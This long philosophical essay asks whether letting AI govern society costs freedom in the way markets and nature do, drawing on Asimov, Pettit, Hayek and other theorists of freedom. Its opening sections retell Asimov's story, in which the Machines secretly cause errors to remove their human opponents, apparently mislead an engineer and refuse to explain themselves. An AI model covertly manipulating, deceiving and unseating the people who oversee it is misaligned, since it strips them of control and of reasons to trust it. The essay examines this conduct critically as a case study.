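# Is ceding decisions to AI different from being subject to markets and nature?

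## The argument that AI would only replace forces nobody controls

People have always lived under forces they do not control, such as the weather, prices, epidemics and war. Some writers conclude that letting AI systems govern society would not take away any freedom, because it would only replace these forces with a new and probably better one. Whether this replacement argument works depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what freedom is, which political philosophers have long disagreed about.

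The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave an early, blunt version of the argument in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). In the story, set in 2052, four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, run the world economy, and war and famine have ended. Like all of Asimov's robots, the Machines obey a First Law that forbids them to harm people or, through inaction, let people come to harm.

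Then small things start to go wrong. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and output drops at a Spanish mercury mine. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, finds that several of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of industrialists and engineers who dislike the Machines. He suspects them of deliberately ignoring the Machines' answers and plans to outlaw the Society.

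Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, thinks he has it backwards. Nobody can really disobey a Machine, she argues, because it treats each act of disobedience as data. It learns how far an executive tends to stray from its answers and skews the next one so that straying produces the best result. The Machines cause the errors themselves, making them just large enough to remove their opponents from positions of influence. The manager of an iodine plant loses out to a competitor the Machine never warned him about, and takes a lesser job there. The canal's engineer insists that the Machine gave him different figures the first time, and resigns. Nobody starves, because a Machine can do only minimal harm to a person, and only to spare a greater number.

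Byerley protests that this means mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies, "It never had any, really." She says mankind was always subject to economic and social forces it did not understand, and to climate and war, but the Machines do understand these forces. Byerley finds this horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

### The premises

Calvin's reply leaves out some steps. With those filled in, the argument runs:

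1. People have always been subject to forces that they neither control nor understand.
2. Subjection to such forces is no loss of freedom.
3. Rule by AI is subjection of the same kind.
4. AI would serve people better than those forces do.

So people lose no freedom by ceding decisions to AI, and they gain something. Ceding a decision here means letting an AI system make it, whether or not people can still overrule the system in practice.

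Calvin states only premises 1 and 4, but the conclusion about freedom depends on the two she leaves out. A person can accept that a drought and a despot are equally beyond their control and still deny that living under a despot is like living through a drought.

Her words "It never had any" also suggest a slightly different argument, that people were never free and so had no freedom to lose to AI. This version doesn't need premise 2, but it still relies on premise 3, because someone who is unfree in one way can become unfree in another. For example, a man confined to bed by illness still loses something if his brother locks the bedroom door.

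### No control lost, no freedom lost, worth it overall

Calvin's reply contains three claims that are easy to mistake for one: that people lose no control, that they lose no freedom, and that the exchange is worth making overall. A person can accept any of these and reject another.

A farmer who depends on rain has no control over his water. If the government builds a reservoir and appoints an official who may open or shut the sluices at will, the farmer still has no control. But he may think he has lost freedom, because he now has to keep the official in a good mood to get water.

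By contrast, a woman who hands her savings to a fund manager gives up control over every trade, but she can dismiss the manager tomorrow, and few people would call her less free. An exchange can also be worthwhile overall even if it reduces someone's freedom. For example, someone quarantined for two weeks during an epidemic can think the quarantine well worth it while accepting that they are not free.

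One can also accept that people would lose no control and still doubt that the exchange is a good one. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, does roughly this in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would displace hunting and gathering, or that states would arise and slavery become common, and Garfinkel concludes that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never controlled its future. He still thinks that AI could turn out much worse by present-day values than farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers. He separates the question of whether the outcome will be worse from the question of whether people will have less freedom to choose it.

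The claim about control is ambiguous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to who has it and at what level. Garfinkel gives the example of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have almost as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less over their own lives. Premise 1 could therefore be true of humanity without being true of the manager of the iodine plant, who had some say until the Machine took it from him.

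### Who makes the argument today

The fullest present-day version comes from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*. He starts from computational irreducibility, his term for the idea that the only way to find out what many processes will do is to let them run, as is often true of the weather. Wolfram expects the same of powerful AI systems. In a world run by them, things would be "just happening" and people would not quite know why. But "we've very much been in this situation before", he writes, because people already live this way with nature. He expects surprises, perhaps some AI counterpart of a hurricane or an ice age, and thinks people will have to arrange their civilisation so that such things do not fundamentally matter to it. Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity’s AI Future*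 (2023) reports a talk in which he repeated the point and added that people had found niches in nature where they could live. Wolfram (2026) reissued the essay as a book, which retains the chapter "A World Run by AIs".

This defends premises 1 and 3. Wolfram considers the objection that people write the rules for AI systems but not the laws of nature. He replies that knowing the rules we gave a system does not tell us how it will behave. That may well be right, but it shows only that AI and the weather are both hard to predict. A moody employer is hard to predict too, but nobody concludes from this that working for him is like being subject to the weather. Wolfram himself draws no conclusion about freedom.

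He also points out differences, some of them minor. Humans have evolved alongside nature for billions of years and have senses and habits suited to it but not to AI, and they take comfort in human rulers who would "feel the effects" of their own mistakes. A difference concerning law seriously weakens the analogy. People can fix a human law that works badly. If they instead wrote a constitution for AI systems and let those systems run the world by it with no further human say, they would face something that they "have to take as it is, and adapt to". AI would then be replacing legislation, which people can change, and the comparison with weather would hold only because they had given up the power to change it.

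In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use more historical examples to argue for premises 1 and 4. They write for Mechanize, a company that works towards automating the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. They say humanity is less like a ship's captain than like "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". Their examples are of people and societies arriving separately at similar results. Two inventors an ocean apart found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than ten thousand years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. They conclude that AI that replaces human labour will arrive whatever anyone chooses, and that people should be glad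 because it may bring cures for disease and an end to chronic pain.

The examples are decent evidence about which inventions appear and roughly when, but much weaker evidence about who holds power afterwards, since democracies and dictatorships have both used telephones. Barnett and colleagues also concede that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Keeping the power to overrule AI is largely a matter of regulating its use, so this concession covers most of the dispute here. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects their determinism outright and argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others.

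Someone can accept Premise 1 without sharing Calvin's cheerfulness. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), the computer scientist Edward Lee describes technology as the product of a Darwinian process in which people supply the mutations. He infers that people may have "never really had control", and remarks that this will not reassure anyone who fears losing it. His essay *Are We Losing Control?* makes the more careful claim that people have much less control than they think, so they may still have some to lose. One reply to Garfinkel argues that if humanity has never had meaningful control, shaping the arrival of AI may be its first and last chance to get any. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), sees AI as a break with the past. Human beings were the most intelligent things on the planet for all of recorded history, and he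 thinks the end of that period puts their destiny mostly out of their hands.

### Advice, decision with an override, decision without one

People can cede a decision to AI to different degrees. An AI system may only advise, in which case it settles a matter only if people follow its advice out of habit. It may decide while people keep a working override, meaning they can in practice notice a bad decision, stop it and replace it, or it may decide with no override.

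An AI's formal title is a poor guide to whether it only advises or decides with no override. Albania has appointed an AI chatbot, Diella, as a minister, and Chin and colleagues count this as an AI system taking over decisions "at least on paper". Asimov's Machines, by contrast, officially only advise. Byerley observes that they have no way to enforce obedience, and one of his regional deputies calls the Machine in his region a labour-saving device that his people could do without. But a Machine that has allowed for each refusal in advance gets the same result whether or not people follow its advice, so it is in effect deciding with no override.

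An override can also exist in name only. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what people need if safety depends on their stepping in: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop or limit the activity. A person may approve decisions without being able to evaluate them. An organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to run essential services without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this kind of dependence to our reliance on power grids, which nobody can switch off without immense damage.

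People can keep control of AI without approving every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that limits on what a system may do, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can keep control effective with less human labour. Overrides can also work. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna gave two thirds of its customer-service chats to AI assistants and cut its staff. Klarna later admitted that it had gone too far, and it was able to start hiring again because there were still people to hire.

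Nobody can overrule a storm, so the comparison with weather fits only AI systems whose decisions people cannot override. People who can still reverse an AI system's decisions are not in the position Calvin describes, and they do not need her argument to reassure them.

### Three ideas of freedom

People have freedom as non-interference to the extent that no agent interferes with them by removing, worsening or misrepresenting their options. They have freedom as self-mastery when they run their lives by their own judgement, which ignorance or compulsion can prevent as surely as another person can. Freedom as non-domination is the republican idea, whose best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree when someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it.

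The strength of the replacement argument depends on which view of freedom we take. If freedom is non-interference, premise 2 holds, because the weather is not an agent and so cannot interfere. But the Machines worsened the plant manager's options, so he lost freedom even on this undemanding view. If the canal engineer is telling the truth, the Machines misrepresented his options, so he lost freedom too. The billions of people the Machines left alone may have lost none.

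If freedom is self-mastery, premise 2 looks doubtful, since people at the mercy of forces they do not understand are hardly running their own lives. Calvin's "It never had any" makes most sense on this view of freedom. An AI system that explained those forces might even make people freer, but the Machines do not explain them. When Byerley asks one to account for its error over steel, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

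If freedom is non-domination, premise 2 again holds, and the argument's success depends on premise 3. If the Machines are the kind of thing that can dominate, then everyone under them is unfree, including the people they feed and never trouble.

"What makes power over someone domination" therefore begins with premise 2 and how having a master differs from suffering a misfortune. "Whether markets and nature are really beyond anyone's control" tests premise 1, and "Whether an AI system can dominate anyone" tests premise 3. "Whether a kind and far more capable AI would still be a master" grants premise 4 and addresses whether good service makes up for unchecked power. The two sections on lost influence use the idea of gradual disempowerment to examine the claim that people lose no control. In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence without a sudden takeover. The two sections on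 contesting decisions return to premise 3 and cover which institutions could keep an override working, so that people never have to simply endure rule by AI.

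## What makes power over someone domination

Premise 2 of the replacement argument is that being subject to forces like the weather doesn't make anyone less free. Most people who accept this also think that slavery makes people much less free, so they need to explain how being subject to a master differs from being subject to the weather. Most republicans now start from the account in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit defines domination as a matter of degree: one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", with choices open to the other.

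### The definition clause by clause

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts removing, worsening or misrepresenting an option as interference, along with credibly threatening to do so. A fine for publishing a pamphlet worsens the option of publishing, because the writer can still publish but has to pay. Pettit explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that a reward the writer can refuse is different, because it adds an option and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

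Domination requires only the capacity to interfere. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets everyone say what they like at election time. The employer still dominates the worker, who speaks without interference only because the employer allows it.

It is hard to say how far this capacity extends. Dorothea Gädeke argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that the idea is ambiguous, and that it may either be far too broad to describe domination as it exists in society or collapse into the older view that only interference matters. Pettit accepts that a mugger dominates his victim for as long as the opportunity lasts, but he denies that everyone who might one day become a threat already dominates. His example is a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back him in taunting a newcomer, the group dominates the newcomer.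 If they would all join in but none of them realises it, such a group might form but does not yet exist. An odd consequence is that an official who has never read the statute that lets him seize crops dominates nobody until he reads it.

Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when nobody checks it and its holder can use it more or less at will. Such power can still be predictable, since a slave may learn to predict his master perfectly and still be a slave. Pettit intends the word as a description, so calling power arbitrary does not mean calling it unjust.

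The last clause limits domination to choices that the other person is able to make. In the earlier example, the bedridden man whose brother locks the door could not have walked out today even if it were unlocked. He loses the freedom to let visitors in, and to leave when he recovers. Pettit gives most weight to what he calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and changing jobs. Someone with unchecked power over these dominates the whole person, not just one of their choices.

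### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose master could whip him at any time but is good-natured and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom is non-interference, this slave is fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on this view, he would also become freer each year as he learned how to stay on his master's good side. Republicans think that learning this makes him better off but no freer.

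Pettit also uses the image of a rider who gives a horse free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider can pull on the reins as soon as it turns the wrong way. If Asimov's Machines can dominate at all, the billions of people they leave alone are in the horse's position.

The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. In 1769 Joseph Priestley argued that Britain's American colonists were in servitude even though Britain governed them lightly, because a power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay the last penny they had. If such a colony wins independence and its new government passes more laws than the empire did, its people experience more interference, but few would say they have become less free.

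But the slave example may prove less than republicans want. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Someone who recoils from the kindly master may be reacting to the idea of owning a person, or to the contempt that goes with it, rather than to unchecked power itself. A fairer test would use a case without those features, such as the two farmers below.

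### Tracking interests and having control

Pettit has changed his explanation of "arbitrary". In 1997 he called power arbitrary unless its holder was forced to track the interests of the people affected, as they saw them. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he calls it arbitrary unless those people control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. If Bob refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

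The 1997 and 2012 versions can lead to different conclusions, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the new wording as a clarification rather than a real change of view. Suppose a distant capital sends an official to run a farming district, along with inspectors who reliably dismiss him if he acts against what the farmers say their interests are. The farmers cannot appoint or remove anyone, or bring a complaint. The official does not dominate them under the 1997 version, because the inspectors force him to track their interests, but he does under the 2012 version, because the farmers have no control over him or the inspectors.

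Someone who thinks the versions are equivalent could reply that the inspectors now have the arbitrary power, since nothing forces them to go on protecting the farmers. If the capital appoints more inspectors to watch them, nothing forces those inspectors to do their job either. Perhaps only the people themselves can reliably force a ruler to track their interests. That is a claim about politics and could be false somewhere, but if it is right, the versions agree in most real cases.

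The republican theorist Frank Lovett defends another account, on which power is not arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows about reliably control it. The three accounts sort officials differently:

| The official's power | Tracking interests (Pettit, 1997) | Control by those affected (Pettit, 2012) | Known rules (Lovett) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He takes crops whenever he likes | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
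| Inspectors force him to serve the farmers' stated interests | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary |
| He takes every tenth field for the king, under a published rule that nobody can bend | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary |

The king's official is a problem for Lovett's account. Being able to plan around the rule helps the farmers somewhat, but they have no say over it, and it exists for someone else's benefit.

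Asimov's Machines are most like the official whom the inspectors watch. The First Law forces them to serve people, but they judge for themselves what is good for people, and the people they rule don't control them. Such a ruler has a fair chance of passing the 1997 version and no chance of passing the 2012 one.

### Why hail is not a master

In *Emile*, his 1762 book on education, the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguishes dependence on things, which is "the work of nature", from dependence on men, which is the work of society. He writes that dependence on things does no harm to liberty, while dependence on men corrupts both master and slave. People can patiently bear the nature of things, but not "the ill-will of another". For example, a child told that there are no more sweets doesn't rebel unless he suspects a lie.

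This is only roughly right as psychology. Rousseau mentions one child who beats the table and another who whips the sea, though he blames their upbringing. The example of the sweets is more useful, because the child goes without sweets whether or not the answer is true, but somebody is keeping them from him only if it is false.

Rousseau goes on to advise teachers to refuse a child without explanation and never relent, so that each "no" is like a wall of brass and the child takes the teacher's will for necessity. This may well make the child calm, but on Pettit's view the child is still under the teacher's power, because people can be dominated without knowing it. So when people feel that some power over them is like the weather, their feeling is poor evidence that it is.

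Rousseau also suggests a cure for dependence on men. If no human power could ever break a nation's laws, he says, dependence on men would turn into dependence on things. A defender of the replacement argument could use this to say that an AI applying rules nobody can bend would be more like gravity than like a king. But Rousseau also wants those laws to express the general will, meaning the will of the citizens as a body. A rule that nobody can bend can still serve a king, as it does in the case of the farmers who lose every tenth field.

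Pettit keeps Rousseau's contrast but bases it on agency rather than patience. In 1997 he held that interference must be more or less intentional, and he still rejects the view that someone can interfere without knowing it. A hailstorm has no intentions, and neither does a tractor that rolls through a fence when its brakes fail, though its owner may owe compensation.

Nature still matters to freedom on this view, because it affects what people can do. A farmer whose well has run dry cannot choose to irrigate, so there is no such choice for anyone to control. An AI system that ended droughts would give her more choices, though she might not be free in making them. Pettit adds that natural misfortune can also expose people to domination, as when a drought leaves the farmer dependent on a single moneylender. It is a separate question whether markets themselves dominate people or only expose them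 to domination in this way.

Thomas Hobbes would have rejected premise 2. On Pettit's reading, Hobbes held that any external obstacle that stops people doing what they want takes away their freedom, whether it is a flooded road or a locked gate. Someone who agrees with Hobbes can still say that AI would only replace one source of unfreedom with another, but they have to accept that markets and nature already take away some of people's freedom.

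### The eyeball test and the tough luck test

No society can remove every power that one person has over another, so Pettit needs to say how much protection is enough. For relations between private people, he uses the eyeball test. People are free enough if they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. A timid man who cowers before a harmless neighbour passes because he has no good reason to cower, while a brave slave who stares down his master fails because the master's power still gives him good reason for fear. A worker who has to laugh at her boss's jokes to keep her job also fails, but someone who laughs at them because she wants to be liked passes.

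Pettit applies the tough luck test to relations with the state. Any law will disappoint somebody. A state passes if the people who lose out can reasonably think they may have had bad luck, and need not conclude that a will hostile or indifferent to their interests was behind it. Suppose a council builds a bypass through a man's orchard. He can be disappointed without being resentful if he had the same say as everyone else in how the council makes such decisions, and it would have listened to him as much as to anyone else. But he has reason to resent the decision if the council always routes its roads through the land of people who voted against it.

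Pettit thinks that citizens have reason to take a state's decisions as they would take bad weather only if they share equally in controlling the state. This is awkward for Calvin's comparison of the Machines with the climate, because people have no share in controlling the Machines.

### Two farmers

Marta and Josef grow the same crop, worth 40,000 a year to each of them. Marta's farm lies in a hail belt, and each year she has a 1 in 20 chance of losing her whole crop. Josef's farm never gets hail, but a local official may seize his crop at will, and the chance that he does so in an average year is also 1 in 20. Each farmer loses 2,000 a year on average and has about a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one crop in 20 years.

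Marta can't influence the weather by being polite, but Josef has good reason to be polite to the official. He may sell the official a horse at a low price, stay away from a meeting about the official's conduct, or decline to testify for a neighbour who has lost a crop. The figure of 1 in 20 doesn't include these concessions, though some of them may be what keeps it that low.

Marta can be upset after a bad year, but she can't reasonably blame anyone. Josef can ask the official why he did it and whether he would have done the same to a friend, and he can resent the answer or the lack of one.

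The remedies are different too. Marta can buy nets or insurance, and these precautions won't affect the hail. But if Josef hides his grain, the official can search the barn, and if Josef insures it, the official may feel less guilty about taking it. Better remedies are a court-enforced limit on when the official may seize crops or a vote that removes him from office, but Josef will need other people's help to get either.

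Finally, everyone in the district knows that the official can ruin Josef, so a merchant may hesitate to side with him in a quarrel. Marta is just as likely to be ruined, but nobody has the power to ruin her, and she can look anyone in the eye. The philosopher Niko Kolodny would treat this difference in standing as central, because he thinks being under a master is wrong mainly because it makes a person inferior. Pettit replies that people under a master will surely complain first that they are vulnerable to him, and only then that they rank below him. Josef's case supports Pettit. If nobody else knew about the official's power, Josef's neighbours would treat him as an equal, but he would still have to stay away from the meeting.

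Pettit says that someone in Josef's position has two reasons to worry. One is the risk of losing the crop, which Marta shares. The other is that he is under somebody's power, which stays true even if the risk falls.

### The objection from probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that Josef has only the first reason. They defend pure negative freedom, which Moen describes as the view that people are free to do something as long as no one prevents them. Carter accepts that liberals often want to condemn forms of power for reducing freedom, but he thinks power does this by making it more likely that someone will actually prevent people from acting. The suspicion that non-domination is just another name for secure non-interference goes back to William Paley in 1785.

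Carter and Kramer can explain Josef's flattery without appealing to domination, because they look at combinations of actions, not just single actions. Suppose Josef criticises the official one year in 16. The official seizes his crop in half of those years and in one in 50 of the others, which averages out at one year in 20. Marta can criticise anyone she likes and still have a 95 per cent chance of keeping her crop. If Josef criticises the official, his chance of keeping his crop is 50 per cent. He is therefore less free than Marta to speak his mind and keep his crop, even though they lose their crops equally often.

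Suppose that the official would never seize the crop, even if Josef insulted him every day. Josef can then do everything that a farmer without such an official can do. Carter and Kramer would say that he has lost no freedom, so the extra unfreedom that republicans see in his position is either already included in the probabilities of interference or doesn't exist.

This objection is strong, and it defeats one common republican argument, which is that non-interference theories get freedom wrong because they imply that a slave can free himself by grovelling to his master. As Goldwater (2020) explains in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Carter and Kramer can reply that the master would interfere if the slave stopped grovelling, and that this is enough to make the slave unfree.

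The best republican reply compares two remedies. If a course in kindness for the official and a court that can overrule him reduced the risk to Josef by the same amount, whatever Josef does, Carter and Kramer would have to count them as equally good for his freedom. Republicans want to limit the official's power over Josef, and only the court does that. Many people will agree that the court does something for Josef that the course does not. But Carter and Kramer can say that this is because courts last longer than good intentions, which is again a matter of probability.

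Goldwater also reports that Carter and Kramer accept a consequence that Pettit finds unacceptable. If unfreedom depends on probabilities, it is only an empirical fact that slavery makes people unfree and that democracy is better for freedom than fascism. Pettit thinks that being a slave is itself a way of being unfree, whatever the master is likely to do. His view won't persuade someone who is content with a very reliable empirical fact.

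Goldwater thinks both sides concede too much. A prisoner who sits still all day is unfree all day, because the walls are actually limiting what he can do, and Goldwater argues that laws and slavery limit people in the same way. If he is right, there can be no master who does not interfere. His argument fits Josef's case, because the official's legal right to seize the crop already denies Josef secure ownership of it. It fits the mugger's case less well, because the mugger's power does not rest on a law or a wall.

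Harbour, in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012), argues that Pettit's answer to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma. On one side, domination would not limit the freedom of a person who thinks it is in their own best interests. Pettit can hardly accept this, since he holds elsewhere that even a welcome hindrance reduces freedom.

Some of Pettit's own writing also supports Carter and Kramer. He says that an agent's ability to interfere may vary with how "psychologically congenial" they find it. A master who could hardly bring himself to use the whip would then have less dominating power than a cruel one. That is close to Carter and Kramer's view and hard to reconcile with the example of the kindly master. Pettit also accepts that social norms, or the prospect of ostracism, can protect people well enough without any law. An official who fears his neighbours' contempt is under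 an outside check, but that check protects Josef by making seizure less likely.

The dispute is therefore about the official who would never seize the crop, whatever Josef did. Republicans say that Josef is unfree under such an official, and Carter and Kramer say that he is not. In practice, Josef can judge the official's character only from some years of good behaviour, and the official may fall ill, take offence or retire in favour of his nephew. A careful estimate of the probabilities has to include these possibilities, so Carter and Kramer also have reason to want a court. They differ from republicans over how much a court is worth when the official seems trustworthy.

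## Whether markets and nature are really beyond anyone's control

According to Premise 1 of the replacement argument, bread prices and hailstorms both happen to people without anyone directing them. Marta's hail fits that description well. Prices are a harder case, because every price involves a seller who asks it and a buyer who pays it.

### Hayek's case for submitting to the market

The best-known case for living with forces that nobody directs comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), a book against central planning. Hayek wrote that planners wanted to replace "the impersonal and anonymous mechanism of the market" with conscious direction towards chosen goals. Somebody has to choose those goals, and he thought a small minority would end up imposing its will on everyone else. In a competitive market, people adjust to one another without orders from an authority.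 When flour becomes more expensive, a baker uses less of it without needing to know whether the cause was a poor harvest or a new biscuit factory. Hayek advised people to submit to prices, which nobody intends, because he saw submission to other people as the alternative.

Hayek agrees with Susan Calvin that people don't understand economic forces, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that nobody should run the economy. The Machines are very thorough central planners. They know far more than any human planner, which would answer the complaint that planners are too ignorant, but they still impose one set of goals on everybody. Someone who follows Hayek accepts premise 2 about markets and has a good reason to reject premise 3.

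### Pettit's comparison with the natural environment

Pettit has different politics from Hayek but makes a similar comparison. In "Freedom in the Market" (2006), he thinks a property system can resemble the natural environment when it has grown out of many people's adjustments to one another, without anyone intending the overall result. The distribution of property limits what poor people can do, much as a mountain range limits where people can travel, but on this view neither subjects anyone to a master.

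Pettit needs some answer of this kind because competition looks like interference under his own definition. He wrote in 1997 that a seller who deliberately undercuts a rival's prices interferes with that rival, even if doing so isn't wrong. According to the political theorist Robert Taylor's *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), the philosopher Gerald Gaus concluded that republicans must see markets as a constant threat to freedom, since anyone able to undercut their rivals would dominate them, whether or not they did it. Pettit replies that the rival can cut his own prices in turn, down to the competitive level, so he isn't permanently at anyone's mercy. This reply works for two bakers of similar size, but it does less for an assistant who loses her job when one of them closes.

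### Why a factory closure is not like bad weather

*Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (*The Review of Politics*, 2019) rejects the comparison between markets and nature. One reason it gives is that people who genuinely resent the natural environment have failed to grasp that resentment is for agents, not objects, and past a certain point we might doubt their sanity. A steelworker who resents the closure of his mill isn't confused in this way, because managers decided to close it and ministers decided how much help the town would get.

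The article then argues that political decisions lie behind market outcomes. To take a flight, someone needs money, but she also needs a passport and perhaps a visa, which states issue. If she can't afford the ticket, states ultimately enforce the airline's right to refuse her a seat. Similarly, a Taiwanese company can take customers from a local firm only because courts, trade bodies and governments have made and enforced a series of decisions that allow it to compete. Factories closed in both the United States and Margaret Thatcher's Britain, but the effect on their workers depended heavily on how each government responded. According to the article, Pettit misses this because he treats a market as a series of exchanges between two people.

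Pettit could reply that nobody intended the overall result, whatever governments did along the way. The article argues that intention doesn't settle the matter, using the example of a flooded house. If a storm floods the house, nobody has interfered with the owner. If a neighbour floods it with a hose, the neighbour plainly has, although the article suggests that vandalism may be a better word for this than loss of liberty. The case is less clear if the storm floods the house because the state never collected the taxes needed to repair the levee. Nobody wanted the flood, but people disagree about whether it was just bad luck, and neither side obviously has its facts wrong. Much of the harm that markets do is like this last case.

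The article is persuasive so far, but it then uses the point against the republican idea of freedom itself. If the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, and markets expose nearly everybody to that possibility, then most people are in the position of slaves. The article treats this as a reason to doubt that republicans understand freedom correctly. Pettit could avoid this conclusion, according to the article, by holding, as Hayek did, that markets take away no freedom because nobody intends their outcomes, but this would push him towards a libertarianism he doesn't want.

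Republicans can give up the comparison with nature without going that far. openDemocracy's *Taking back economy* contrasts the libertarian view that ownership is a natural relationship with the republican view that ownership presupposes law, even if only informal custom. On the republican view, a property system is not much like a mountain range, because people can amend it. Republicans then have to show on other grounds that markets can be free of masters.

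### Competition and the power to leave

Taylor offers such a reason. He thinks republicans should celebrate competitive markets because competition restrains arbitrary power, much as the rule of law does.

He begins with a market that has no competition. For much of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated the labour market of Butte, Montana. When a town has only one employer, a miner who falls out with his manager has nowhere else to work. The company can pay him less than his work adds to its revenue, and if it pays him more, it does so out of charity. It can also pay some groups less than others, or refuse breaks.

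Now suppose that many companies want the same miners and that the miners can change jobs freely. A manager who underpays or bullies his men will lose them to another mine. He can't interfere at will, because supply and demand set the wage, and he can't interfere with impunity, because losing workers costs him money. Adam Smith noticed something similar about shopkeepers and craftsmen, who served hundreds of customers and were "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them".

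Real labour markets fall between these extremes. Even a large city may have only a few hospitals, and Taylor reports that they often coordinate what they pay nurses. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed not to solicit one another's employees, which led to an antitrust settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Leaving also costs money, and in *Republicanism and Markets* Taylor accepts that a right to leave can hurt people who can't afford to use it. No-fault divorce helped many wives escape bad marriages, but it also let husbands threaten to abruptly leave wives who had no income of their own. In an abusive firm, the workers with the best prospects leave first, and those who stay have less influence without them. Taylor therefore wants governments to pay for exit through measures such as relocation vouchers and a basic income. He also thinks these measures have to be introduced together,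 since weakening unions while employers are still colluding, for example, may leave workers worse off.

Taylor considers the objection that if nobody in a perfectly competitive market can influence prices, then everyone is powerless over something that matters a great deal to them, which seems an odd sort of freedom. In reply, he describes a state that uses a lottery to allocate places in popular schools. Nobody controls how the balls move, but the public has endorsed the lottery, and officials supervise it to keep it fair. Taylor thinks markets are similar, provided that a democratic legislature approves of them, writes the property and contract law they need, and keeps them competitive.

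This is a good defence of markets, but it doesn't help the replacement argument. Calvin needs markets to be beyond people's control, whereas Taylor thinks markets are compatible with freedom partly because voters keep control of the rules. He says nothing can replace having a say in national political decisions, since most people can't afford to move to another country. A democracy could perhaps approve an AI system on the same terms as a school lottery, but it would need the power to inspect and withdraw the system. People lack that power when AI decides with no override.

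### Can a market be a master?

William Clare Roberts, a political theorist who reads Karl Marx as a republican, thinks a market can dominate people even if no single person in it does. In *Dismantling Domination*, a Truthout interview with C. J. Polychroniou, he explains that domination means being subject to the "whims or caprice of others". In a market, the others are countless buyers and sellers whom nobody can identify. For example, a baker might want to make rye bread because she thinks it is better for people, but if her customers want white, she has to bake white or close. Nobody has given her an order, so she has nobody to ask for a reason. Roberts thinks this applies to owners as much as to workers.

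Kandiyali (2022), in *Should socialists be republicans?*, replies that anonymous, scattered buyers have no unified will and so can't be a master. Prices also restrain people from acting on a whim, since an employer who keeps sacking good workers out of spite is likely to go out of business. If we accept Pettit's definition of domination, Kandiyali has the stronger argument.

But Kandiyali thinks Roberts has identified a real loss of freedom and misnamed it. In Kandiyali's view, the baker lacks self-mastery because other people's purchases determine what she makes. He asks us to imagine a lottery replacing the market in deciding economic outcomes. Republicans would have to say that people living under the lottery were free, since they have no master. Kandiyali expects most socialists to disagree, because the decisions those people live by would not be their own. Marx wanted producers to manage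 their dealings with nature together, instead of being ruled by those dealings "as by the blind forces of Nature". Calvin uses the same comparison to console Byerley, but Marx saw it as a reason to change things.

In *The Capitalist Cage* (2020), the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis argues that the state enables one class to dominate another. He asks us to imagine a man who finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. The man dominates her, but only as one individual dominating another. It becomes structural domination, meaning subordination that rules and social arrangements produce, if somebody has been pushing women, and only women, into pits. In his view, the state does the pushing under capitalism by enforcing private ownership of workshops, land and machinery, so people who own none of these must work for people who do.

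People can hold power over others without conspiring to. Vrousalis describes a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, in which a few prisoners squeeze through gaps in their cells and become guards themselves. The proportion of guards stays at about 1 per cent throughout the prison's long existence. Nobody planned this, and the guards need no shared plan, since each has selfish reasons to keep the gaps small. Yet the prisoners are still under the guards' power. This is a counterexample to the idea that people have no master if nobody intended their situation. Both Hayek's view and Pettit's comparison with nature depend on that idea.

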